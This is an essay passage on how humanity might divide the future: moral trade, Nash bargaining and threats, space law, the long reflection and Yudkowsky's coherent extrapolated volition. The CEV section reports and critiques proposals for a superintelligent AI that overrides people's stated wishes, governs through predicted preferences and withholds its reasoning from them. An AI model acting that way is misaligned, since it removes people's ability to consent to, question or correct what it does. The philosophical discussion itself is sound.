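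Two groups can also use the same resources to make something they both value, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good. Suppose one group values only bliss, the other values only wisdom, and each owns a galaxy. If each builds its ideal society, it gets 100 units of value from its own galaxy and perhaps nothing from the other. If they fill both galaxies with people who are 80% as blissful and 80% as wise as possible, each group gets 80 from each galaxy, or 160 in total. Both value systems would survive, although neither group would get its ideal society.

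Hybrid goods are less promising when each group has very specific requirements, because anything that suits one will usually be nearly worthless to the other. Similar groups can also find it harder to trade than very different ones. For example, two groups that care most about worship but worship different gods want the same temples for incompatible purposes. Either could make a better deal with a group that mainly cares about the environment.

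People who hold a view also need something to trade with and permission to use what they buy. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if power is concentrated in a few hands, fewer moral views will take part in the bargaining. A majority that can ban whatever it does not value could also prevent a minority from getting what it wants, however much the minority offers. Quebec's shopkeepers, for example, could not have bought the right to put up signs in English only.

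### How power sets the terms

If several agreements would benefit both sides, they still have to choose one. Tomasik examines a dispute between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if that means losing most wild habitats. The two sides are racing to build the first AGI, and the winner will control the future. Each rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so if they are evenly matched, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

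They can do better by agreeing. The ecologists care most about large animals and the diversity of species, so the welfarists could remove mainly insects and keep some of everything. Some ecologists might even accept lifelike robot animals that do not suffer. If W is what the welfarists get and E is what the ecologists get, Tomasik uses this formula for the best possible agreements:

E = 100 − W²/100

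The welfarists' first 20 points take only 4 from the ecologists, while their last 20 take 36.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among such agreements. Each side's gain is the difference between what it gets from the agreement and what it could expect without one. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. When the sides are evenly matched, that product is

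(W − 50) × (E − 50)

On Tomasik's curve it is largest when the welfarists get about 61 and the ecologists about 63.

If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning the race, the product becomes (W − 20) × (E − 80), which is largest when the welfarists get about 33 and the ecologists about 89. (Tomasik checks only every second value of W and finds 34 and 88.) The welfarists gain 13 points by agreeing and the ecologists only 9, so the weaker side benefits more from the deal. But the welfarists still get 28 points less than in the even case, only because their chance of winning is lower.

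Tomasik accepts that compromises inevitably reflect power, even though most people feel that everyone deserves an equal say. He therefore advises movements not to settle too early if they expect to grow, just as the founders of a promising company might refuse to sell it.

This advice can also prevent agreement. If both movements expect to grow, each may believe it has a 65% chance of winning. No point on Tomasik's curve gives both sides 65, so they will fight, even though at least one is overestimating its chances. Better forecasts would help, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest trustworthy AI could provide them. They are less sure that AI can solve the rest of the bargaining problem, since a party may hold out for more even when everyone agrees on the facts.

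Bargaining becomes harder with more parties. Some may leave and make a separate deal, and theorists have proposed at least three ways to extend solutions like Nash's to larger groups. Distance makes it harder still. Tomasik calculates that representatives from the edges of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years across, would need 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre, even at the speed of light. He thinks the universe would be easiest to divide before anyone launches probes. The parties could give each group its own region or send the same agreed mixture everywhere. He prefers the mixture because no group could then cheat by colonising more than its share.

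### Threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill contrast threats with trades, which can leave both sides glad that they met. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably wish that Alice had never existed.

A threat can do harm even if nobody carries it out. If the ecologists in the evenly matched example commit themselves to creating extra animal suffering should the talks fail, the welfarists can expect only 20 without an agreement, instead of 50, while the ecologists can still expect 50. Nash's rule then gives the welfarists about 48 and the ecologists about 77. This leaves the welfarists worse off than if nobody had been able to bargain, since they would have expected 50 from an even race without threats.

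Carrying out threats could do far more damage. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying them out, and each unit spent this way does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The harm would slightly outweigh the good done with the other 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing such threats is very valuable, even if it takes many resources. They add that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, in which case extortion would gradually transfer resources to people with worse views.

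The parties would have to agree to any law against threats, and those who gain from threats might refuse. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a threat. An ecologist who says she will restore more wilderness if the talks fail may be threatening the welfarists or simply describing what she always meant to do. To tell which, a judge would have to know what she would have done if the welfarists had not existed.

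### Goods that everyone values a little

When two groups each value every extra unit as much as the last, hybrid goods can at most double what each group gets, by giving it full value from both galaxies instead of one. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a different kind of trade, whose gains grow with the number of participants. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons but that none of them values enough to pay for alone, such as reducing poverty in distant countries.

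Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each owner can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Owners value a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000 units and a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, whoever owns it, at one unit. They do not care about other people's simulations. If each acts alone, each chooses simulations and gets 1,000 units. If they all choose civilisations, each gets 1,000,000 units, one from every galaxy.

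The owners face the same free-rider problem as Bostrom's million people. An owner who went back to simulations while the others kept the agreement would get 999,999 units from the other galaxies and 1,000 from their own, which is 999 more than they would get by cooperating.

Voluntary contracts do not easily solve this problem. The owners could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but then one stubborn or confused person could block it. If the contract needs only 90% of owners, each can hope to be among the 10% who benefit without contributing. Forethought finds that such contracts usually fail in populations of realistic size unless the gains are enormous. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that they have no reason to contribute. Taxes are more reliable, and Forethought favours a wide distribution of power and a government that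 can tax people for goods they vote for.

The wide distribution matters in this example because a dictator who owned all million galaxies would fill them with simulations, which the dictator would value a thousand times as much as the civilisations. But the result depends on what people want. If everyone wants a fixed amount for themselves and will give the rest away, a dictator might leave more to give away than millions of owners who each kept that amount. And people who always spend the same fraction of their wealth on good causes, as many seem to do today, would not give more even if their money went further.

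Another route requires no government. Under evidential decision theory, a person should choose the action that would be the best news about the world. If the universe contains vast numbers of beings who reason alike, one person's choice to fund the shared good is evidence that many others choose the same. Even a dictator might then choose civilisations over simulations, and nobody could expect to gain by leaving others to fund the shared good. Forethought takes this idea seriously, but the argument works only for people who accept evidential decision theory and believe that distant strangers reason as they do.

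These agreements could also eliminate value systems. Forethought counts people living according to the owner's own culture among the goods that only their owner values. If the million owners were a million small peoples, each with its own language and customs, the agreement would replace every culture with something they all liked a little. Each people would consider this an improvement by its own standards. Someone who values cultural variety for its own sake might still regret the result, and would have to persuade enough of the owners to count variety among the goods they share.

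People might also agree on something narrower than the good of everyone. In another of Forethought's examples, a billion of the world's ten billion people are nationalists of the same country and value benefits to their nation a hundred times as much as the universal good. They get ten times as much value by cooperating with each other as by cooperating with everybody. People could even unite around something harmful, such as punishing wrongdoers far too severely.

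### Where the starting shares come from

Consent seems to give a negotiated division an advantage over a levy or a vote, because nobody has to accept a trade that leaves them worse off than they would be without it. But if Alice steals Bob's farm and then offers him half of it in return for his labour, Bob may do well to accept, and his acceptance still does not give Alice a right to the other half. Even without theft, the stronger party may take unfair advantage of the weaker one's lack of alternatives, as employers do when they pay desperate people very low wages.

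Under a theory that derives moral claims from bargaining, super-beneficiaries could not use their greater capacity for well-being to claim everything, since they would get only what their bargaining power could secure. But Shulman and Bostrom object that such a theory comes "perilously close" to the view that might makes right, and that it gives no guidance to a party who wants to help the vulnerable even if they have nothing to offer.

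Lloyd defends markets partly because people can set the starting shares fairly and then let trade improve on them. In his theory, the banker's confidence in each moral view determines that view's share. Nothing comparable sets the shares of the universe, so we need some other justification for who owns what before trading begins.

One rule is first possession, which gives an unowned thing to whoever takes it first. It is easy to apply and can prevent fights over who owns what. For distant stars, however, it rewards speed, which drives the race to colonise. The winners would then enter negotiations owning nearly everything and would set the starting terms of any trade.

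Under John Locke's more demanding rule, people can come to own unowned land by working on it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Someone who fences a field in a nearly empty country meets this condition. The condition is much harder to meet when the supply is finite and the "others" include everyone who comes later, because each person who takes a star leaves fewer for the next.

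Robert Nozick weakened the condition, so that an owner need only leave others no worse off than if the thing had remained unowned. This makes it far too easy to claim the stars. People on Earth get almost nothing from other galaxies today, so a company could take a billion of them without making anyone worse off in Nozick's sense, and the people who lost the chance to use those galaxies would have no complaint.

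Equal shares would avoid giving an advantage to whoever arrives first. If nobody made the galaxies, nobody seems to have a better claim to them than anyone else. But dividing them equally among everyone alive at one time would leave out everyone born later. If new people also received shares, a group could increase its total by having more children or copying its members, much as the faction in the previous section could increase its votes.

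Equal shares for each value system would be no better. A religion with a billion followers would get the same share as a philosophy with one follower, and any movement could double its share by splitting in two. Someone would also have to decide which sets of beliefs were different enough to count separately.

Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively propose minimum shares rather than a complete division. They think the case is strongest for giving everybody access to at least a fantastically good life. They find it weaker for giving everybody at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no aliens have a claim to them, and weaker still for giving present humanity as a whole a significant fraction, perhaps 10%, with broad distribution.

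These minimums differ widely. If there are 10^21 stars, a quadrillionth of them is a million stars. Giving that many to each of eight billion people would take 0.0008% of the universe. If the same people shared 10% equally, each would get 12,500 times as much. The 0.01% for humans in Shulman and Bostrom's example would be enough to give everyone a quadrillionth, but it is a thousandth of the 10%.

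Bostrom and Shulman also think it very plausible that past generations should get some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation, and possible that they should count equally with the living. By a common estimate, around 110 billion people have died, compared with about eight billion now alive, so equal treatment would give the dead more than 90% of the allocation. Others could use that share to carry out the wishes of the dead, promote their values or make approximate replicas of them.

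A share for the dead could return resources to value systems that have already disappeared, which a bargain among the living would probably not do. The Cathars, for example, might get land where volunteers could live by their teachings. But someone would have to interpret what the dead wanted, and the living would have an interest in concluding that the dead wanted much the same things they do.

Even fair starting shares could quickly become unequal. Forethought expects people who are easily satisfied to sell most of what they own to people who always want more. If everyone received a million stars tomorrow, someone who could not pay the rent might sell all of them for a house. The seller would be better off by their own standards, but such sales would also select for people with unlimited wants, who would own more and more of the future. A ban on selling the last part of one's share would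 slow this down, but it would keep poor people from buying a house they might need more than the stars.

When the bargain is made matters for a similar reason. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who still need ordinary comforts care most about those, so a bargain made now can give them most of what they want. Once they are rich, they may care mainly about goods they can never have enough of, and a bargain would then satisfy them much less.

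### What space law allows

States have already agreed, in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, that none of them may appropriate outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. A government therefore cannot come to own Mars by planting a flag or building a base there. Every state is free to explore and use space, and each must authorise and supervise what its companies do there.

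The Outer Space Treaty does not mention mining, and lawyers disagree about what people may do with the materials they find. Some compare the Moon to the high seas, which no state owns but where people who fish own their catch. Others argue that taking resources for profit amounts to appropriating the place they come from, or that it conflicts with the treaty's statement that the use of space should benefit all countries. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and put their exploitation under an international system, but none of the leading space powers has ratified it.

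Several countries have adopted the reading that favours miners. In 2015 the United States passed a law that entitles its citizens to own and sell the space resources they extract, and disclaims any American sovereignty over celestial bodies. Luxembourg passed its own law in 2017, followed by the United Arab Emirates and Japan.

The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, support the same view internationally. NASA (2026) describes them as practical principles for cooperation among countries in its Artemis lunar exploration programme. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. They also plan to use temporary "safety zones" around their operations, where others should give notice and coordinate to avoid harmful interference. Critics worry that a zone around the best ice on the Moon could become a property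 claim in practice.

On 19 October 2026, Uzbekistan became the 77th country to sign the Artemis Accords (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The Accords have wide support, but they are not legally binding, and most countries have not signed them. The signatories cannot settle among themselves what the other countries are entitled to.

The distinction between owning a place and owning what one takes from it makes sense for a small mine, but much less for a machine that turns an entire asteroid into computers. The machine's owner would own all the asteroid's material without ever having claimed the asteroid itself. At that scale, a right to keep what one extracts has the same effect as a right of first possession.

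Bostrom and Shulman think states should supplement the treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over space resources. Even within the solar system, most resources are beyond Earth, so a society with access to them could grow far larger than any society without it. It might then take what it wanted at little risk. States are more likely to accept limits while none knows which will reach those resources first.

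### Those who cannot bargain

Nash's rule gives little to parties without power. If the ecologists are certain to win their race, they can expect 100 without any agreement, so they have reason to refuse any agreement that gives the welfarists something. Any claim the welfarists have to better treatment must then come from morality or from somebody else's power.

The wild animals in Tomasik's example are in a worse position, because the two sides are bargaining over them. He imagines a compromise that removes 60% of the suffering animals, which might please both sides. The remaining animals would go on suffering under an agreement that nobody asked them to accept and they could not have understood.

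Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly note that groups that suffered discrimination often improved their position by protesting, striking and persuading others, but chickens cannot do any of these things. Digital minds designed never to complain might not be able to either. Future people cannot bargain because they do not exist yet.

Others can bargain on behalf of digital minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if most people care little about these minds, a minority who care a great deal could pay the rest to treat them better. This could help enormously where better treatment requires only a small sacrifice. But the minds' protection would depend on how rich their supporters were instead of how much they suffered. Others would also learn from the payments that they could profit by threatening to cause suffering, since people who will pay to prevent suffering will pay more if there is more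 of it to prevent.

A better arrangement might give those who cannot bargain their own shares, managed by trustees. Bostrom and Shulman's proposal for the dead shows that a share's owner need not be able to negotiate. Trustees for animals could refuse an agreement that left too many animals suffering, and trustees for future people could keep some galaxies unclaimed. The trustees would have nothing to bargain with until they received these shares, so the size of the shares could not depend on how well they bargained. Those who already hold power would have to set the shares aside before bargaining began, and accept less for themselves.

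## Leaving the decision to long reflection or an idealised human will

A bargain gives people more of what they already want, which is little help if they want the wrong things. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that settlers who left Earth a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery across the galaxy. Settlers leaving sixty years ago would have taken segregation, and those leaving today might take factory farming.

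Two proposals would take the decision away from people as they are now. Under the long reflection, humanity would make itself safe and postpone irreversible choices while it worked out what to value. Under coherent extrapolated volition, a powerful AI would predict what people would want if they had already done that thinking, and act on the prediction.

### What would have to wait

Ord proposed the long reflection in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival. Humanity would first reach "existential security", in which the risk of extinction or any other permanent ruin is very low. It would then take its time deciding what kind of future it wanted before starting to create it. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes an interview in which MacAskill imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what matters. He thought this delay trivial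 for a species that might last billions of years.

Ord gave more detail in a discussion of Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026). He wrote that he and MacAskill had never proposed banning all new technology, so a malaria vaccine, for example, would not have to wait. People would postpone only radical steps, such as spreading across the galaxy, launching a fleet of self-copying probes or building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), until they were sure that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer way to proceed. Ord would ideally allow thousands of years for the long reflection, and he calculates that humanity could wait up to millions of years before it lost an appreciable fraction of its future.

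He does not want an official debate either. He thinks philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved people's morals over thousands of years without any formal structure, and he wants this messy process to continue.

Stocker doubts that humanity could make itself safe without first making some of the choices it is supposed to postpone. To end the danger of nuclear war, for example, people might need a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Either would be a momentous and perhaps irreversible decision about how people should live. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* relays a similar objection, that reducing existential risk often conflicts with keeping moral options open, so it may make no sense to do one before the other.

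Dai thinks part of the danger comes from the people who would do the reflecting. He writes that humans are bad at philosophy, do not realise how bad they are, care a lot about status, and are easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. They might end the reflection early out of overconfidence, or talk themselves into a permanent mistake. Dai therefore expects humanity to be secure only after it has largely corrected these flaws.

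Ord replied that it still makes sense to deal with the current urgent dangers before settling down to think, though he called this order a simplification. He expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That seems right for a trap that makes people miserable, but people may not want to escape one that changes their values, however slowly it develops.

### Who would enforce the delay

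Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, argues that a ban on irreversible change would have to restrict ordinary life. Many small choices, each easy to undo, can add up within a few decades to a change that people could reverse only at enormous cost. Millions of people buying cars, for example, can cause a city to be rebuilt around roads without any of them deciding that it should be. To prevent all such changes for centuries, an authority would need far more intrusive powers than it would need to prevent nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson says that this really would deserve the name "world government".

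He also fears that the delay might never end. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values might come to think it ideal. If ending the delay required a strong consensus, a small group of them could block every proposal to do so.

Ord calls the ban on all change a straw man. He and Hanson disagree less than Hanson's title suggests, since Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But even a narrow ban would need an enforcer if it lasted for thousands of years. The enforcer would need much of the power of a singleton, even if it rarely used that power, because it would have to be able to stop every launch and every superintelligence project anywhere.

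Stocker explains why people would keep trying to break the ban. If the first group to reach the galaxy could keep it, each group would have a selfish reason to leave before the others. Once everyone expected somebody to leave, waiting would be pointless. A 10,000-year delay would have a 90% chance of lasting only if the chance of somebody breaking it were no more than about one in 95,000 each year.

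Economic growth would make enforcement harder. *Liberalism Forever* points out that an economy growing at 3% a year becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries. A forbidden launch that would take 1% of the world's yearly output today would then take less than 0.003%. Enforcers would have to watch more and more people or hold back growth.

*For A Deep Reflection* proposes a much shorter delay, because AI may soon do more thinking in a few years than people could do in a thousand. A ten-year delay would have a 90% chance of lasting if the risk of a breach stayed below about one in 95 each year, which is far more plausible. But Ord meant the reflection to come before superintelligence, so that people could decide whether to build it. Stocker similarly argues that people would first have to build any machine that could finish the reflection in days, and might make a terrible mistake on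 the way.

The machine's defenders must also decide what to do with its answer. According to *Liberalism Forever*, they could force society to obey, which would be illiberal, or let the machine argue its case like everyone else, in which case it might persuade hardly anyone.

### Whether the delay could be legitimate

A worldwide vote might give the delay some legitimacy at the start, but most of the people who had to live under it would be born after the vote. Stocker asks why 500 generations should give up their own interests for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. He quotes the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether anyone really wished to condemn the living to hold up a floor for others to dance on.

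A defender of the delay could answer that waiting leaves later generations free to choose, whereas settling the galaxy might not. This is a good answer for people who live after the delay, but a weaker one for someone who spends her whole life wanting to found a colony and dies in year 4,000. Even if the delay isn't meant to favour any way of life, it would suit people who are content on Earth much better than it would suit her.

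The rule for ending the delay matters too. If ending it requires near-unanimity, Hanson's small group can keep everyone waiting. If a bare majority is enough, a majority that grows impatient at any point in 10,000 years can launch the probes, and nobody can call them back. Over time, support for the delay would also become weaker evidence in its favour, because people would have grown up in a society organised around it.

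Stocker adds that such a society might find it hard to judge itself. Aristotle, who lived among slaveholders, defended slavery. Philosophers who owed their livelihood to a ban on leaving Earth might likewise find reasons to defend it.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested an initial goal for the first superintelligent AI. The AI would try to work out what humankind would want under better conditions, and then do it. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

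The AI would start with the wishes of everyone alive (about six billion people in 2004) and give the programmers' wishes no more weight than anyone else's. It would then predict how each person's wishes would change if that person were improved in several ways.

People would know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. They would also think faster and better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks might think of a simple method after another week, and would then prefer it.

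People would also be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve, that protecting others is an excuse, and that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI does not count the murder as something he wants.

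Finally, the AI would assume that people had "grown up farther together" and predict how they would influence one another, rather than what each would become alone. Throughout, it would leave out any desire that a person would not want counted.

### Where the wishes conflict

Some predictions would be more reliable than others, and Yudkowsky describes several ways they can fail. A person's volition may be too unpredictable, or it may contradict itself, as when someone would complain whether or not they had a banana. It may also be so far from the person's present outlook that nobody could explain it to them.

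The AI would act only where people's predicted wishes agreed strongly enough. It would consider how strong and settled a wish was as well as how many people held it, so a strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop us from destroying the cheesecake that already exists.

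Yudkowsky expected more agreement than the news would suggest. He thought some conflicts rest on factual mistakes and others on impulses people would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because enemies want opposite things, while the goodwill of people such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King towards everyone adds up. If the predictions still conflicted, he wanted the AI to leave the options open rather than force an answer, or to shut down if it could find nothing that humanity wanted.

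Within two days of writing these rules, Yudkowsky partly changed his mind. He thought a large enough majority of predicted wishes should be able to rewrite the whole process without compromising. He meant the process only as a starting point. It might produce a constitution, a legislature or a different kind of AI, and people might eventually take over by voting directly.

### Hypothetical consent

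Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under certain conditions, whether or not they have given it. Dworkin objected that Rawls's imagined contract binds nobody, because nobody has made it. We do sometimes rely on hypothetical consent, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious stranger who would surely agree, but it no longer justifies operating if the patient wakes up and refuses.

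Yudkowsky accepts almost the same rule for human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, other people should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. Yudkowsky's reason is that humans are too bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering in each other's lives for their own good. He makes an exception for a superintelligence. If Fred orders it to grant a disastrous wish and to stop warning him, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred.

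The exception may be right for a wish that would kill Fred at once, but it is harder to extend to governing the world. Predicting more accurately what people would agree to does not mean that they have agreed, just as, for Estlund, knowing best does not give someone the right to rule. Raz's account of authority is more favourable to the AI, because the AI would help Fred act on reasons he already has. But the more its prediction relies on a changed version of Fred, the less clear it is that those reasons are his.

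Yudkowsky writes that the system, which he calls a CEV, "has no moral authority", and that nobody would have to agree with it. It would still need a justification, because it could override any government. On a mailing list, he argued that the collective volition would itself make the decisions about the AI's code, rather than being something external that a separate AI tried to satisfy. In a sense, then, humanity would be governing itself. But the humanity in charge would be a predicted one, and real people could not question it. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not show them its reasoning, in case they stopped working out their own philosophies.

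As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considers a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and says only yes or no. This might prevent a catastrophe, but the judge would need to tell moral progress from corruption. He points out that many Americans of 1800, including some who opposed slavery, would have been horrified by the America of 2000.

### Choices made before anyone reflects

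The programmers would have to decide whose wishes to use and how to improve them, and both decisions affect which values survive. Fred loses his murderous wish because he disapproves of hatred, but under the same rule a man who despises his own mercy might become more ruthless. Predicting how people would grow up together suits people who are improved by company, but it may not suit a hermit who thinks company corrupts. Because the AI acts only on shared wishes, a value that few people hold could get little active help, even if its holders had thought about it more carefully than anyone else.

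Minorities could fare much worse. Yudkowsky imagines that 80% of people remain selfish after all the improvements and 20% care about fairness. The 80% might vote to exclude the 20%, or to make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too. He calls this a real possibility but refuses to prevent it by writing a list of rights into the system. He expects that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and he thinks that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. He would rather let the programmers switch the system off.

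If the first version failed, he would let them try others, up to three in total. Going through sixteen versions to find an outcome they liked would be gerrymandering. The cap limits their influence but does not remove it, and he admits that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision.

His best defence is that the proposal is fair. He imagines members of al-Qaeda who are building such an AI and are honestly afraid of getting it wrong. Neither they nor we would advise the other side to build in its own morality, but each might advise the other to include everybody and to look beyond what people now believe. The proposal is therefore easier to defend as a fair procedure than as one based on consent, though it is fair only to those whose wishes the AI would count.

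### Animals, digital minds and future people

The process would exclude animals at first. Yudkowsky suggests that the predicted majority of humans could decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, and he says later generations might see keeping them in cages as a crime. If that majority refused, the chimpanzees would have no way to appeal.

Including them from the start would raise a difficulty that he sees even with human babies. A six-month-old does not want to become an adult, so an AI that extended the baby's wishes might turn it into something no parent would recognise. He prefers to leave such questions to the collective, because a collective process could later decide to give every individual their own way, while one that began with separate individual wishes could not later become collective.

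Digital minds raise the problem of copying again. If the AI counted every mind equally, a faction of one million that doubled daily could outnumber eight billion humans by the thirteenth day. Counting only biological humans would exclude uploads who had been full citizens until they changed bodies. The AI's predictions might also create new minds, since a detailed enough model of a person might be conscious. The AI would then be creating and deleting conscious beings to find out what others wanted. Yudkowsky would require models that are not conscious, though he accepts that this could bias the results, including on the question of which models are conscious.

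Yudkowsky gives the future great weight because it may contain trillions of lives or more. But he thinks some of the key decisions rightfully belong to people alive now, because later minds will grow out of theirs. The AI he proposes would look ahead for what we would come to regret. That protects our later selves better than it protects people we might create but never come to resemble. He also guesses that the process might adopt a bill of rights that binds all later systems, even if humankind changes its mind. This would protect future people from some horrors, but it would also lock in a decision they had no part in.

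Future people fare better under the long reflection in one respect, because those born during it can join the debate. Animals would still depend on human advocates. People now kill about 200 million chickens a day, and at that rate they would kill more than seven trillion in a century of reflection. Ord's version would allow people to end factory farming in the meantime but would not require them to. A ban on superintelligence might delay the creation of many digital minds, although Stocker worries that people might create and destroy trillions of conscious AIs before the reflection began.

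### Whether people would come to agree

Both proposals work best if people who think for long enough reach the same view. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. They ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good, and would also want to bring that future about because it is good. Someone may want to help the poor, for instance, but not want to change course on learning that something else matters more.

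People already agree that health and wealth are good, but both are useful for almost any aim, so the agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied desires would both cure malaria. Later, the first might fill a galaxy with blissful minds that want hardly anything, and the second might consider that a waste.

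Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, whichever way they went. After 100 miles, even a one-degree difference in direction will have put them about 1.7 miles apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement is poor evidence that they would still agree after much more of it.

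The comparison with walkers assumes that nothing leads people towards the same values as they reflect. If something did, people who started with very different values might end up agreeing. Moral facts are the obvious candidate.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement is more likely if there are moral facts, but they expect those facts to seem strange or even alien to most people. Philosophers disagree about whether believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may choose not to learn truths that would make them give up what they love; otherwise, everyone could learn the truth and carry on as before.

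If there are no moral facts, people might find it easier to live up to their own moral views, but they would have less reason to converge. On the simplest such theory, the better outcome for me is just the one I prefer, and people prefer different things. A subtler theory appeals to what I would prefer after ideal reflection, but nothing outside us determines which kind of reflection is ideal. People may differ over whether to trust simple principles or intuitions, and over how far reflection should take them from their starting point.

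Even two people who came to care only about pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including some that nobody has ever had, and on which brains or computers produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a small difference between the two people's answers could make each one's ideal future look nearly worthless to the other.

Someone who rejects moral facts can still expect some convergence. Minds that evolved to live in groups may have enough in common to be persuaded by similar arguments, and better information would end many disputes. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that better information would help, but they think it would leave far too much open. A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* raised the further difficulty that the order in which people learn things may affect what they conclude. Someone who reads Western philosophy first may judge Eastern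 philosophy differently from someone who reads Eastern philosophy first. An AI that predicted what a person would think if they knew more would have to choose the order in which they learned it.

### Progress, advice and wealth

Ord is optimistic largely because of past moral progress. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that we judge history by values that history itself produced, so it naturally seems to have been moving towards them. If liberal values spread because they helped industrial economies, they may lose that advantage once human labour has no economic value. The same change can also be progress on one moral view and decline on another. A total utilitarian might regret that American families became smaller, since the United States would have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman.

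AI advisers would help people reflect, but people might not want to follow the results. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who suspects that after countless years of ethical thought they would no longer give their partner's interests special weight. Few people would cancel their partner's birthday present because of that suspicion. Greater wealth could make people more generous, since they would run out of things to buy for themselves, but so far the evidence for this is weak. The world's billionaires hold $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

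Even people who would eventually agree might never get the chance to act on their agreement. Humanity could go extinct first, or make an early decision that nobody could reverse. Some false ideas might spread so easily, and discourage doubt so effectively, that hardly anyone escaped them. Evolution might also determine the future before anyone chose it. Everyone could share the same moral view and still fail to act on it together, like Bostrom's million people who let the eudaemonic type disappear. Evolution is an especially serious obstacle for the long reflection, which would give uploads thousands of years to multiply.

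In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to 5–10%. Because this is an average over possible futures, 5% could mean a one-in-twenty chance of the best future and otherwise a worthless one, or the certainty of a future one twentieth as good as the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in moral trade than in agreement.

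Some later writers are more hopeful. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that careful thought is worthwhile even if morality is not objective, just as someone who thinks beauty is subjective would still plan carefully before trying to make the universe beautiful. This is true, but it shows only that reflection helps each person by their own standards. It gives no reason to expect two people to want the same universe.

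*Liberalism Forever* compares a moral visionary who retreats to the desert with an evangelist who talks to anyone who will listen. The visionary keeps his views pure but may die without followers, while the evangelist may spread hers but risks learning that she was wrong. Views should improve if open argument favours truth over catchiness, but Moorhouse and MacAskill's worry about false ideas that spread easily is a reason to doubt that it does.

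The paper also questions whether a good future needs moral agreement, since markets can satisfy preferences even when people are selfish. It concedes that this is less reassuring to anyone who thinks pleasure, art or friendship is valuable whether or not people prefer it.

### A state from which good futures stay within reach

MacAskill has since proposed a more general aim, viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection would be one version. MacAskill compares viatopia to the position of a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. Unlike Ord's reflection, viatopia is meant to guide society through the arrival of superintelligence, so it does not depend on delaying superintelligence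 for thousands of years.

MacAskill borrows Rawls's idea of primary goods to describe what such a society would need. Knowledge, material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and to trade would help people pursue almost any future. The society should also encourage people to reflect on their values and help better arguments win over time. He presents this list as provisional.

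Nagel's objection to Rawls seems to apply here, because abundance and advanced technology are most useful to people who want to rebuild a galaxy. A society that supplied these goods would keep many futures open, but it would make some much more likely than others.

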